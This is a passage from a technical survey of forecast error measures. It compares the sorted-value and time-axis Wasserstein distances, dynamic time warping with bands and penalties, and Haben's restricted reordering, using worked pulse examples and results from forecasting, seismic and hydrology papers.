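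| Forecast | Bias | Distribution | Sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Any misplaced pulse | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Flat 0.5 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| All zeros | 2 | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Ramp, one step early | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ramp, reversed | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

HyTEST describes the sequence part as error in the ordering of values, or timing. It is a poor timing score on its own because it is 32 whether the pulse is one hour or three hours late, and flattening the forecast reduces it. A half-height pulse that is one hour late has a sequence error of 16, and a flat line, which gives no timing, has a sequence error of 0.

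### The gradient

As a training loss, the sorted distance is easy to differentiate as long as no two forecast values are equal. If the forecast value at step i is the r-th smallest of the forecast, then

$$\frac{\partial\,(H\,W_2^2)}{\partial \hat{y}_i} = 2\left(\hat{y}_i - y_{(r)}\right).$$

Training therefore moves each forecast value towards the outcome value of the same rank, wherever in the horizon that value occurred. Shuffling the hours of the outcome would leave the gradient unchanged, so the gradient contains no information about timing.

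Suppose an untrained model puts a pulse of height 2 at step 6, two hours late. The gradient of the Wasserstein loss is −4 at step 6 and zero elsewhere, so training makes the pulse taller without moving it. The squared-error gradient is −8 at step 4 and +4 at step 6, so training builds a peak at the right hour and removes the late one. Adding the two losses with equal weight would cancel the entries at step 6, so the model would start a new peak at step 4 without removing the late one.

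Once the late pulse has reached its full height, the gradient is zero everywhere, as it is under DTW. For a forecast of all zeros, the eight values tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which hour gets the entire gradient of −8. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* deals with the jumps by treating sorting as a transport problem, which can then be smoothed. Smoothing does not supply the missing timing information, but allowing only pairings between nearby steps, as some measures with limited tolerance do, can restore some of it.

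### Fern and the case for sorted values

Wang's paper, the source of the ramp example, proposes the sorted distance for scoring long forecasts. It also introduces Fern, a forecasting model that shifts, stretches and rotates random noise to produce a forecast. Fern's design also uses optimal transport, but this does not affect how the distance scores a finished forecast.

Wang argues that pointwise errors treat a correct prediction that arrives early or late as entirely wrong. DTW partly addresses this, but Wang objects that it is computationally heavy and non-differentiable. Wang offers the sorted distance as an alternative that rewards sharp forecasts even when they are out of phase, and proposes using it alongside MSE to check whether the model predicted the right values, regardless of when.

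The ramp is a poor illustration because the sorted distance equals the squared error both on it and on the ramp twice as steep, so the fourfold increase that Wang criticizes in MSE remains. DTW, which Wang sets aside, halves both errors. The objection about gradients barely distinguishes DTW from the sorted distance, since both have a gradient almost everywhere and that gradient jumps at ties. The objection about computing time is sound.

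#### Lorenz-63

Wang's experiments are a better example than the ramp. They include Lorenz-63, a system of three equations originally used as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. Its state loops around one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular intervals. Each model received 336 steps and predicted the next 336. The table gives averages over two training runs. The last column is the difference between the first two columns, which is the error due to order.

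| Model | MSE | W2² | Due to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 21.66 | 4.41 | 17.25 |
| ModernTCN | 26.02 | 5.96 | 20.06 |
| PatchTST | 38.89 | 10.56 | 28.33 |
| TimeMixer | 43.21 | 10.09 | 33.12 |
| DLinear | 76.55 | 39.34 | 37.21 |
| Koopa | 95.50 | 11.05 | 84.45 |

DLinear beats Koopa on MSE, but its W2² is more than three times as large. Wang puts the standard deviation of the system at about 8, so a flat forecast at the mean would score about 64 on both measures. Both models are worse than that on MSE. Koopa produces roughly the right range of values at the wrong times, while DLinear also gets much of the range wrong. Wang describes DLinear as collapsing towards guessing the mean. Neither forecast is suitable for predicting the state at a particular step, but Koopa's is a much better guide to how far the system will swing.

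Wang counts Fern as the winner in 19 of the 21 synthetic scenarios, although another model is ahead of it on both measures in at least three, according to the paper's figures. The gains on real data are modest. On ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, Fern's MSE of 10.97 equals PatchTST's, and its W2² is higher, at 5.75 against 4.83. For both models, and for TimeMixer, DLinear and Koopa, roughly half of the squared error would remain even with the forecast values in the best possible order, so timing can explain at most about half of their error.

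#### The GARCH case

A model can do well on the sorted distance even when its MSE is poor, as the results for GARCH-Base show. GARCH is a model of financial returns in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. Of the seven models tested, PatchTST has the worst MSE (0.271) and the best W2² (0.174), while Fern has the best MSE (0.227) and the worst W2² (0.220).

In this system each value is the current volatility multiplied by a new random number that averages zero. Past values help predict the size of the next value but not its sign, so a flat line at zero has the lowest expected squared error. With the parameters Wang used, the long-run variance is 0.25, and the flat line would score about 0.25 on both measures. Fern's two scores are close to 0.25 and to each other, which suggests that its forecasts were nearly flat. PatchTST's forecasts fluctuated more. Because the direction of each move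 was unpredictable, the extra fluctuation raised its squared error, but it also brought the spread of its values closer to the real one.

Whether this deserves a better score depends on the user. A bank estimating how large its losses could be next month might prefer a path with realistic swings, but a trader who relied on the forecast for Tuesday would be acting on noise.

#### How Wang used the distance

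Wang did not train any model on W2. All of them trained on the Huber loss, a pointwise error that grows with the square of small errors and in a straight line for errors above 1. The sorted distance came in afterwards, as a reported score and as one part of the criterion for choosing which version of each model to keep during training:

$$0.1 \times \mathrm{MSE} + 1.0 \times \mathrm{MAE} + 0.1 \times W_2^2,$$

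where MAE is the mean absolute error. Its influence on that choice was probably small. With Fern's test scores on Lorenz-63 (an MAE of 2.39), the three terms are 2.17, 2.39 and 0.44, so W2² contributes about 9% of the total. The experiments are evidence about W2 as a measure. They do not test it as a training loss.

### The sliced distance and effective prediction time

Wang's paper also reports the sliced Wasserstein distance, which one summary table labels "WD", the same label used for the sorted distance. Unlike the sorted distance, the sliced distance treats each forecast of H values as a single point in H-dimensional space, so the forecasts in a test set form one cloud of points and the outcomes form another. The calculation projects both clouds onto 500 random directions and averages the 500 one-dimensional distances.

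Because every direction gives each time step its own weight, the sliced distance can detect a consistent delay. Suppose that the real pulse is at step 4 every day and the forecast puts it at step 5 every day. The sorted distance is 0, while the squared sliced distance averages 4, the same as the MSE. It has a blind spot of its own, however. Suppose instead that half the days have their pulse at step 4 and half at step 5, and the forecasts get every single day the wrong way round. The two clouds are then identical and the sliced distance is 0, because the calculation does not keep track of which forecast belongs to which day. (DistDF, one of the training losses in the family that Wang and colleagues call distribution balancing, also compares distributions over many series.)

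Wang pairs the distributional scores with effective prediction time (EPT), the first forecast step at which the absolute error exceeds one standard deviation of the training data. If the error never gets that large, EPT equals the horizon H, and a higher EPT is better. On Lorenz-63 with a horizon of 336, Fern's average EPT was 187 steps, compared with 106 for PatchTST, 93 for TimeMixer and 80 for DLinear. Wang suggests that if several models have an EPT of about 190 at this horizon, the later steps are useful mainly for studying how the models fail, not for acting on.

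EPT reintroduces timing in its strictest form. If past values in the pulse example had the same standard deviation as the outcome, 1.32, the pulse one step early would have an EPT of 3, because its first error above the threshold is at step 3. Every other wrong forecast in the example, including the row of zeros, would have an EPT of 4. EPT thus scores an early event below a missed or late one, and the flood basin operator would not rank them that way. It does order the ramps sensibly. With a standard deviation of 1.12, again taken from the outcome, the early ramp never exceeds the threshold and gets the full 4, while the reversed ramp exceeds it at step 1.

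### Why chaotic systems are different

Comparing sorted values ignores the order of events, which is sound for chaotic systems, though it would be an odd way to judge most forecasts. In these systems, two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long the gap takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Wang's longest horizon for Lorenz-63, 720 steps, is about 6.5 Lyapunov times, over which a small error grows some 650 times. No model can predict the state at step 720 from realistic measurements.

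The system's long-run behaviour is still predictable. The state stays on the same two-lobed shape, and over a long enough run it spends a fixed share of its time in each region. These shares make up its invariant measure. A model that visits the right regions in the right proportions has learned something true about the system, but a pointwise score would mostly penalise it for being on the wrong lobe at a given moment.

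The two kinds of score disagree in this way at 720 steps. Fern's MSE was 63.5, about what a flat line would get. TimeMixer's was 50.7 and PatchTST's was 51.4, although TimeMixer's average has a standard error of 15. Fern's sliced distance was 4.9, compared with 10.4 for TimeMixer and 9.9 for PatchTST. Wang interprets this to mean that geometry persists after pointwise prediction becomes impossible. The result also fits the earlier account of hedging.

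Muskulus and Verduyn Lunel applied Wasserstein distances to time series in 2011, and Wang cites their paper among several that arrived at similar ideas independently. The work goes back to Muskulus's 2010 Leiden dissertation, *Distance-based analysis of dynamical systems and time series by optimal transport*, which uses the distances between systems to plot each one as a point on a kind of map. *Wasserstein distances in the analysis of time series and dynamical systems* (Verduyn Lunel, 2016) summarises the method. The method uses a recorded series to reconstruct a system's long-term behaviour as a probability distribution over phase space, the space of all states the system can be in, and then computes the Wasserstein distance between each pair of distributions.

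The reconstruction step turns each series into short runs of successive values, which preserves the local order that sorting single values loses. It relies on Takens' embedding theorem, which *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) describes as giving the conditions under which a system's full state can be recovered from partial observations. The table shows how much preserving local order matters in the ramp example. It gives the least total transport cost from the forecast's runs to the outcome's, for runs of one to four values.

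| Values per grain | Early ramp | Reversed ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sorted distance) | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 (squared error) | 4 | 20 |

With runs of two, the reversed ramp no longer gets a perfect score, because (3,2) differs from (2,3), but the pulses one and three steps late still score 0. With runs of three, the ranking matches the one most people would choose by eye. Wang's version corresponds to the first row, so the dynamical-systems literature supports comparing distributions but offers less support for discarding all order.

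The method also needs a long enough record. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a dynamical-systems view of time series, describes comparing a real system with a model of it through their occupation measures, which record where each trajectory spends its time. It notes that Wasserstein distances handle the case where the two visit different regions, which the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence handles badly. Those comparisons run each system for a chosen length of time, but Wang's windows of 336 steps cover only about three Lyapunov times and a few loops around the lobes. Two stretches of the true Lorenz system taken from different moments would therefore not score 0 against each other. At that length, W2 still partly measures whether the forecast was on the right lobe. Wang also computes both W2 and the pointwise error over the whole horizon, which mixes predictable steps with unpredictable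 ones. One could instead use a pointwise error up to the effective prediction time and a distributional score after it.

The town's electricity demand is not chaotic in this sense at a horizon of one day. Its daily cycle is predictable, and a forecast that moved the evening peak to six in the morning, leaving the other values in place, would be bad but have a sorted distance near zero. The sorted distance suits a planner who wants to know how many hours next year will exceed a cable's capacity. Planners already sort a year's hours by demand for that purpose, and call the result a load duration curve. The battery owner and the basin operator need a penalty that depends on how many hours an event is misplaced by, which they can get by measuring how far demand must move along the time axis.

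## Wasserstein distance along the time axis

Wasserstein distance along the time axis measures timing errors in hours. It treats each hour's demand as a pile of sand and finds the least work needed to move sand between hours until the forecast matches the outcome. The two series must have the same total, so the usual method divides each by its own sum. The score is then the average number of hours a unit of demand has to move.

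### Running totals

No search is needed to find the cheapest way of moving the sand. Let P̂(t) be the share of the forecast's total that falls in steps 1 to t, and P(t) the same share for the outcome. If the forecast has 30% of its demand by step t and the outcome has 50%, then 20% must cross the boundary between steps t and t + 1, whatever happens elsewhere. Adding up the crossings gives

$$W_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \left|\hat{P}(t) - P(t)\right|.$$

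The table shows the sum for the flat forecast in the pulse example, in eighths of the total.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast, running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Outcome, running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 16 eighths, or 2 steps. The amount of computation grows in proportion to H, as it does for mean squared error. The hours are already in order, so this version does not need the sorting that comparing values requires.

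Many applications square the distance each unit travels, which makes long moves more expensive. The table gives both versions.

| Forecast | Distance (steps) | Squared version |
|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 0 | 0 |
| One step early | 1 | 1 |
| One step late | 1 | 1 |
| Three steps late | 3 | 9 |
| Flat 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| All zeros | undefined | undefined |
| Ramp, one step early | 0.33 | 0.33 |
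| Ramp, reversed | 1.67 | 3 |

On these pulses, the score grows with the delay, unlike MSE, DTW and the sorted-value distance. The temporal distortion index also grows with the delay, but computing it requires the full table of H × H cells. A pulse at step 8 scores 4, without the odd effects that DTW has at the edge of the horizon. The score also penalizes stretched demand, which DTW does not. The six-hour block of 4s is 1.5 steps away from the real pulse, although its DTW distance was zero.

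### Size errors

The half-height pulse gets a perfect score, and so would a pulse of height 400 at step 4, because dividing by the total removes any error in overall size. Forecasters have to score that error separately. The distance is also undefined for a forecast of all zeros, because its total is zero. This can happen when the event falls on the last step and the forecast puts it one step late, outside the window.

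Other size errors still affect the score, but they appear as timing errors. Adding 1 to every value of a perfect pulse forecast gives a score of 1.33 steps, worse than forecasting the full pulse one hour late, because two thirds of the forecast demand is now spread evenly across the window. Getting the balance between two events wrong also adds to the score. If the outcome has pulses of 4 at steps 2 and 7 and the forecast has 5 and 3 at the same steps, both pulses are on time, but an eighth of the demand must move five steps, which gives a score of 0.625.

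The score also depends on the choice of zero level. The pulse example records demand above the usual level. If that level is 20 and the forecaster scores total demand, only 4 of the 164 units are out of place when the pulse is one step late, and the score falls from 1 to 0.024. The half-height pulse then scores 0.024 as well. A forecaster who wants to measure the timing of the evening peak therefore has to subtract the usual demand first.

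### Fitting a model that shifts events

The strongest case for the time-axis distance comes from models with a parameter that moves a whole event in time. In full waveform inversion, seismologists guess the speed of sound in layers of rock, simulate waves travelling through those layers, and adjust the guess until the simulated waves match the recorded ones. A wrong speed makes a simulated wave arrive early or late.

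*Application of the Wasserstein metric to seismic signals* (Engquist and Froese, 2013) compares two triangular pulses of height 1 and half-width 1, one shifted by s. The summed squared difference is about 2s² for small shifts. Once the pulses stop overlapping, at s = 2, it stays at 4/3 (the paper gives 2, but each triangle contributes 2/3), so an optimiser that starts beyond that point has a zero gradient. The squared Wasserstein distance is s² at every shift.

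Signals with several peaks also create false minima in the squared error. Suppose the outcome has two pulses of height 4, three steps apart, and the forecast has the same pair shifted by 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps. The summed squared errors are 64, 64, 32 and 64. An optimiser would get stuck at a shift of three steps, where one forecast pulse coincides with the wrong real pulse. Seismologists call this cycle skipping. The Wasserstein distances along the time axis are 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the squared version, *The quadratic Wasserstein metric for earthquake location* (2017) cites a proof that the distance is convex in a shift, a stretch or a partial loss of amplitude, so varying any one of these creates no false minima.

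Engquist and Froese also simulated waves from two layers of rock with varying depths and speeds, and the Wasserstein distance gave a much better surface for minimising than the squared difference. In another test, random noise clearly changed the squared difference between two wavelets but left the Wasserstein distance almost the same, because noise that is too high at one moment and too low at the next can be evened out by moving mass a short way along the time axis. In *Optimal Transport for Seismic Full Waveform Inversion* (2016), an optimiser working from noisy data started with twelve wave speeds, each 0.25 too high, and recovered all of them to within 0.0091 after 132 iterations. These were small synthetic problems, but the method has since spread. The toolkit in *Automatic Differentiation-based Full Waveform Inversion with Flexible Workflows* (2024) offers a smoothed Wasserstein distance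 as one of its standard objectives.

The advantage is smaller for a neural network that outputs a separate value for every hour, because squared error already has a usable gradient there. The time-axis distance has one too, unlike DTW and the sorted-value distance. With a single real pulse at step 4, the score is the average distance of the forecast demand from that step:

$$W_1 = \frac{\sum_t \hat{y}_t\,|t-4|}{\sum_t \hat{y}_t}.$$

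For the pulse three steps late, the slope is −0.75 at step 4, −0.5 at steps 3 and 5, and −0.25 at steps 2 and 6. Training therefore raises a hump in the forecast around step 4, the correct time. The slope at step 7, where the late pulse is, starts at zero and turns positive once the forecast has some demand nearer to step 4. Training on this distance alone does not determine the height of the peak, so the loss also needs a term for size.

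### River flow

In *Hydrological objective functions and ensemble averaging with the Wasserstein distance*, Magyar and Sambridge (2023) tested the distance on hydrographs, which are graphs of a river's flow over time. They invented a series of storms and ran them through a simple catchment model, in which a store fills with rain and drains faster as it gets fuller. Two of the model's three parameters control the shape of the hydrograph, and the third sets how much of the rain reaches the river.

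They then shifted each storm in the rainfall record by a random amount of time, to imitate imprecise measurements, and fitted the three parameters to the true river flow. A fitted model could not match the flow exactly because its rain arrived at the wrong times. They repeated this for 500 random rainfall records, minimising either root mean squared error or one of several versions of the squared Wasserstein distance.

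The Wasserstein versions gave median estimates closer to the true values for all three parameters, and their estimates varied less between records. In the example that Magyar and Sambridge plotted, fitting to squared error produced peaks that were too low and flows that stayed high for too long, which is the hedging that Goeber and Wilson described for rain maps. The peaks in the Wasserstein fits were still slightly low.

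The optimiser started from the true parameters in all 500 trials, so they show where each measure has its minimum but not whether an optimiser could find it from a poor guess. Magyar and Sambridge tested that in a second experiment, using a model with two parameters that control how long rain takes to reach the river and starting the optimiser from a grid of guesses. With squared error, it reached the right answer only from guesses within a certain region and otherwise stopped at false minima. With the Wasserstein distance, it succeeded from more of the guesses. Magyar and Sambridge acknowledge that the optimiser gets trapped only when the guess is fairly poor, and that trying every combination of the two parameters would also work.

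The setup of both experiments favours the Wasserstein distance, because the fitted model had exactly the same form as the one that generated the data and the only errors were in timing. On a real river, the model's form is wrong, and a parameter may affect shape and volume together.

Magyar and Sambridge also discuss an objection from Ehret and Zehe. If the model puts too much water into one storm, the calculation moves the surplus to the next, unrelated storm, which adds a lot to the distance if the dry spell between them is long. They suggest cutting the record into individual storms and scoring each separately. This would remove the false timing error from the earlier example with pulses of 5 and 3, though each storm would then need its own score for size.

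### Unequal totals

The simplest way to restore the size error is to add a penalty. Magyar and Sambridge used

$$W_2^2 + \gamma \times (\text{forecast total} - \text{real total})^2,$$

where γ is a weight chosen by the user. For the half-height pulse, the penalty is 4γ. At γ = 0.25 it scores the same as a full pulse one hour late, and at γ = 2.25 the same as one three hours late. The choice had little effect on their fitted parameters in the 500 trials, because no parameter affected both terms much. The row of zeros remains undefined.

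An alternative, the hydrograph–Wasserstein distance, skips the division by the total. It lines up the halfway points of the two running totals and moves any surplus to the nearer end of the window, as if the water had arrived before the record began or after it ended. If each hour's demand sits at the middle of its hour, the pulse one step late scores 4, the flat forecast 22, the half-height pulse 32.5, the pulse three steps late 36 and the row of zeros 65. Every forecast now has a score, and the row of zeros has the worst. However, the score for missing demand depends on how far the event is from the ends of the window. Extending the horizon to 16 steps, with the event still at step 4, raises the half-height pulse's score from 32.5 to 168.5. In the 500 trials, this version did worse than the one with the penalty.

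Unbalanced transport methods allow the two series to have different totals. *OTW* (2023) adds a sink that absorbs the surplus, with a penalty set by the user. Its computing time stays proportional to H, and it smooths the absolute values so that the gradient does not jump. *The Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao metric for waveform based earthquake location* (2018) uses a distance that can either move demand or create and destroy it in place, with a parameter for the balance between the two, so signals with different totals need no rescaling. Once moving an event adds more to the distance than deleting it and creating another, the penalty for a delay stops growing.

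### Negative values

Wasserstein distance requires nonnegative values, but temperatures, seismic waves and demand relative to its usual level can all be negative. Adding a large enough constant to both series makes them positive, but the event then becomes a smaller share of the total, as it did with the usual level of 20 in the town example. Engquist and Froese rejected that option because it distorts the transport. They instead computed one distance between the positive parts of the two signals and another between the negative parts, then added the two.

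Comparing the parts above and below the usual level separately works well for a wave, which has plenty of both. It works less well when the forecast is slightly above the usual level and the outcome is slightly below, because the two values then belong to different comparisons. Each part must also be rescaled separately, so a small dip in an otherwise high day can count as much as the evening peak.

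### Telling early from late

The distance is the same for a pulse forecast one step early or one step late, but the sign of the gaps between the running totals shows the direction. The forecast places demand too early where its running total is ahead of the outcome's, and too late where it is behind. Summing the two kinds of gap separately splits the distance into an early part and a late part. For the flat forecast, these are 0.75 and 1.25 steps.

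A basin operator who considers lateness twice as bad can double the late part of the distance. The pulse one step late then scores 2, the early one still scores 1, and the flat forecast scores 3.25. The calculation still takes H steps. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (2020) applies a similar idea to warehouse stock, charging storage costs when stock arrives too early and the cost of lost sales when it arrives too late.

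Subtracting the early part from the late part gives a signed delay, which equals the difference between the centres of mass of the two series. It is −1 for the early pulse, +1 for the late one and −1.67 for the reversed ramp. Opposite errors cancel, so a forecast of half-height pulses at steps 3 and 5 has a signed delay of 0 but a distance of 1. Flood forecasters often use a simpler measure. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) subtracts the time of the observed peak from the time of the forecast peak, so positive values mean a late forecast. This compares only the highest points of the two curves.

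### Recent uses in forecasting

Forecasting papers often mention Wasserstein distance, but few use it to measure how far demand must move along the time axis. *DistDF* (2025), for example, compares joint distributions of past and future values, because a dataset usually contains only one outcome for each history. It does not measure the delay in hours for any single series.

*The Relevance of AWS Chronos* (Baron and Karpinski, 2025) scores forecasts of daily bike rentals by earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance. It describes the rides as a density over days but gives no formula, and the reported scores suggest a distance between values rather than along the time axis. For casual riders in the one-week test, the score of a forecast that repeats the previous week rose from 0.87 to 1.24 as the history grew from two weeks to five. The forecast itself cannot have changed,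 so a distance in days would have stayed the same. The score rose in exact proportion to the mean absolute scaled error, which divides by a typical past error, so the distance must be in rides.

The time-axis distance is most common in forecasts of event sequences, such as the next purchases on a bank card. The usual score, optimal transport distance, is the smallest total weight of the moves, insertions and deletions that turn the predicted list of events into the real one. *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models* (2025) and *EVIL* (2026) both use it to judge long forecasts. It handles lists of different lengths, but researchers must choose the weight of each type of edit. *ADiff4TPP* (2025) sets the weights for deleting and moving to 1. If inserting an event also has weight 1 and moving it has weight 1 per step, the pulse one step late scores 1,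 the same as a forecast of no event. The pulse three steps late scores 2, because deleting it and inserting a new one has a lower total weight than moving it. The double penalty therefore returns for any delay of more than one step. If inserting and deleting each have weight 4, the pulse three steps late scores 3 and the forecast of no event scores 4.

Osin, Surkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Realism VS Accuracy* that the ranking of forecasting methods is sensitive to these costs. They replace the costs with a one-to-one matching of predicted and real events, and measure each numerical error relative to that of a simple baseline. *HoTPP Benchmark* (2024) points out that researchers usually compute the distance on a fixed number of events, so a correct prediction just beyond the cut-off can count as a miss.

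For regular series, *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in recorded data, uses a measure closely related to the time-axis distance. It takes the number of hours between the centres of mass of the predicted and observed day, measured around a 24-hour clock so that 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart. On two of eleven datasets, including the electricity-transformer dataset ETTh1, the version of the model with the lower squared error had the larger timing error. The differences in timing error were often tiny, at most a few minutes where the real peak hardly moved from day to day, but reached 1.57 hours on one electricity dataset where the peak did move.

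## Measures with limited tolerance

Dynamic time warping (DTW) and the sorted-value distance ignore delays of any length, so in a week-long forecast an evening peak that comes a day late could score as well as one that comes an hour late. Most users would tolerate only a short delay. The measures in this section ignore shifts of up to a user-chosen limit of w steps and penalise longer ones.

### Warping inside a band

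Sakoe and Chiba limited the warping path to a band around the diagonal, now usually called the Sakoe–Chiba band. Step i of the forecast may pair with step j of the outcome only if |i − j| ≤ w. The DTW recursion is unchanged, except that cells outside the band are set to infinity. With w = 0 only the diagonal is left, and the result is the summed squared error. According to *Proximity Forest 2.0* (2023), a paper on classifying time series, the band has no effect once w reaches H − 2. A narrow band also reduces computation. At a horizon of H = 720 with w = 3, DTW fills 5,028 cells instead of 518,400.

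With w = 1, the forecasts with a pulse one step early or one step late score 0, and the forecast with a pulse three steps late scores 32. In the last case, the real pulse at step 4 can pair only with forecast steps 3 to 5, and the forecast pulse at step 7 can pair only with outcome steps 6 to 8. All of these steps are zero, so each pulse adds 16 to the score.

Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, call the band a "crude step function", since warping carries no penalty inside it and is impossible outside. An older alternative, weighted DTW (Jeong, Jeong and Omitaomu, 2010, *Weighted dynamic time warping for time series classification*), multiplies the cost of each cell by a weight that grows with its distance from the diagonal, along an S-shaped curve. The pulse three steps late matches the real one exactly, so every cell on its path has zero cost whatever the weight. Weighted DTW therefore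 penalizes a late pulse only if its height is also wrong.

Le Guen and Thome avoid this problem by writing the band and the weights as a penalty added to each cell's cost. If the penalty equals the number of steps from the diagonal, the pulse one step late scores 3 and the pulse three steps late scores 15.

Herrmann and Webb's own version, amerced DTW, adds a fixed amount ω to the score for every move that is not diagonal. A pulse k steps late needs k such moves to leave the diagonal and k to return, so it scores 2kω, up to a maximum of 32, the score without warping. The table compares amerced DTW with the band.

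| Steps late | Band, w = 1 | Band, w = 2 | Amerced DTW, ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 | 24 |

Amerced DTW rises steadily with the delay, but ω is harder to choose than w because it depends on the units of the data. If demand is ten times larger, ω has to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

### Reordering by at most w steps

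Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*, wanted a score for the demand of single homes, where people do much the same things each day but not at the same times or in the same order. They allow the forecast's values to change places, provided that none moves more than w steps, and take the reordering that fits the outcome best:

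$$E_w = \min_{P}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left|(P\hat{y})_t - y_t\right|^4\right)^{1/4},$$

where P runs over all the permitted reorderings. The fourth power makes missed peaks dominate. A miss of 4 adds 256 to the sum, while being 0.5 too high at all eight steps adds only 0.5.

Finding the best reordering is an assignment problem, in which each of the H forecast values is matched to a different one of the H observed values so that the total error is as small as possible. Haben and colleagues put the error of every pairing in a table, enter a huge number wherever |i − j| is greater than w, and solve the problem with the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm. The running time grows roughly with H³, which is trivial for a day of 48 half-hours but means about 373 million basic steps at a horizon of 720.

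Banded DTW and the restricted reordering both reduce to a pointwise error when w = 0. When w = H, banded DTW becomes ordinary DTW. The reordering becomes unrestricted and, with squared costs, gives the sorted-value distance. The next table uses squared costs for both measures, to match the scale of the earlier sections, and adds a forecast of a two-hour peak, with a 4 at steps 4 and 5.

| Forecast | Squared error | Banded DTW, w = 1 | Reordering, w = 1 |
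|---|---|---|---|
| One step early or late | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps late | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Half height, on time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flat 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| All zeros | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Two-hour peak | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Ramp, one step early | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ramp, reversed | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Haben and colleagues object that DTW can merge repeated peaks with little or no penalty, as it does with the two-hour peak. Reordering uses each value exactly once, so the extra hour of demand has no equal value to match and adds 16 to the score. They also object that DTW preserves order. Suppose a household runs a heater (4 units) and then a washing machine (2 units), and the forecast reverses them within the same two hours. Reordering with w = 1 gives a score of 0, while DTW gives 8, the same as squared error.

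Order matters more for a town's demand, and the reversed ramp shows the risk of setting the limit w too high. Its reordering score is 20 at w = 0, 16 at w = 1, 4 at w = 2, where it ties with the early ramp, and 0 at w = 3. The limit therefore has to be short compared with the rises and falls that the forecast should get right.

Neither score satisfies the triangle inequality at intermediate limits, because shifts within the limit can add up to one that exceeds it. With w = 1, the distance is zero between pulses at steps 4 and 5 and between pulses at steps 5 and 6, but 32 between pulses at steps 4 and 6.

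#### Training, and early versus late

The gradient is zero for a pulse within w steps of the real one, as it is under full DTW. Beyond w steps, the gradient gives some information about timing. For the pulse three steps late at w = 1, training lowers the forecast at step 7 and raises it at one of steps 3 to 5, depending on the software's tie-breaking rule. Training can therefore bring a peak to within w steps of the right hour, but no closer.

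Haben and colleagues suggest that a score for battery planning should penalise late peaks more than early ones, so that the battery is charged before demand rises. An owner deciding when to discharge a full battery may prefer the opposite. Either preference is easy to build into the band, which can extend further on one side of the diagonal than on the other. If only early forecasts may warp, the pulse one step early scores 0 and the pulse one step late scores 32. A one-sided limit does not work for reordering, because whenever one value moves later, another has to move earlier to fill the gap. Forbidding moves in one direction therefore forbids all moves.

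### The test on 600 households

Haben and colleagues first tested the error measure on an invented load curve with 20 points and one peak. This table gives the scores, calculated with the fourth power.

| Forecast | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Peak in the right place | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Peak slightly displaced | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
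| Peak far away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At w = 3 the score no longer distinguishes the slightly displaced peak from the accurate one. Haben and colleagues therefore also report the mean displacement, the average number of steps the values moved. It is 0 for the accurate forecast and 0.6 for the displaced one.

They then took ten weeks of half-hourly smart-meter readings from 600 British homes and forecast the last week in three ways. The first, the flat forecast, was the average of the previous seven days. The second repeated the same day of the previous week. The third, the averaged adjustment, started from the median of past weeks, reordered each past day to fit that baseline, and averaged the results, so that peaks at slightly different times lined up instead of being smoothed out. The limit on time shifts was three half-hours. The table counts the homes where each of the other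 two beat the flat forecast.

| Forecast | Beat flat on both errors | Only after reordering | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's usage | 105 | 270 | 225 |
| Averaged adjustment | 360 | 208 | 32 |

Without reordering, the flat line did at least as well as last week's usage in 495 of the 600 homes because of the double penalty. A network operator who relied on the pointwise error might have concluded that forecasts for these homes were useless for planning batteries.

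The improvement after reordering is partly automatic. Reordering never raises a forecast's error and leaves a flat line's error unchanged, so even a forecast with peaks at random hours would improve relative to the flat one. Haben and colleagues checked for this in three of the homes by comparing how far the forecast's peaks moved with how far they would move under random matching. In the home with regular habits, the peaks moved little whatever the limit. In the other two, they moved about as far as under random matching when the limit was below ten half-hours, so the lower error probably came from matching unrelated peaks. The same may be true of some homes in the middle column.

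The error is still used as a secondary score. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) includes it to deal with the double penalty but ranks the models by mean absolute error.

### Windows and neighbourhoods

Another approach compares how often an event occurs within a window instead of matching individual steps. Meteorologists developed it for patchy rain, and Owens adapted it to time series. For each window of n hours, Owens computed the share of hours in which the solar wind was faster than 500 km/s in the forecast and in the observations, then averaged the squared difference between the two shares over all windows. The windows slide one hour at a time so that the result does not depend on where they begin.

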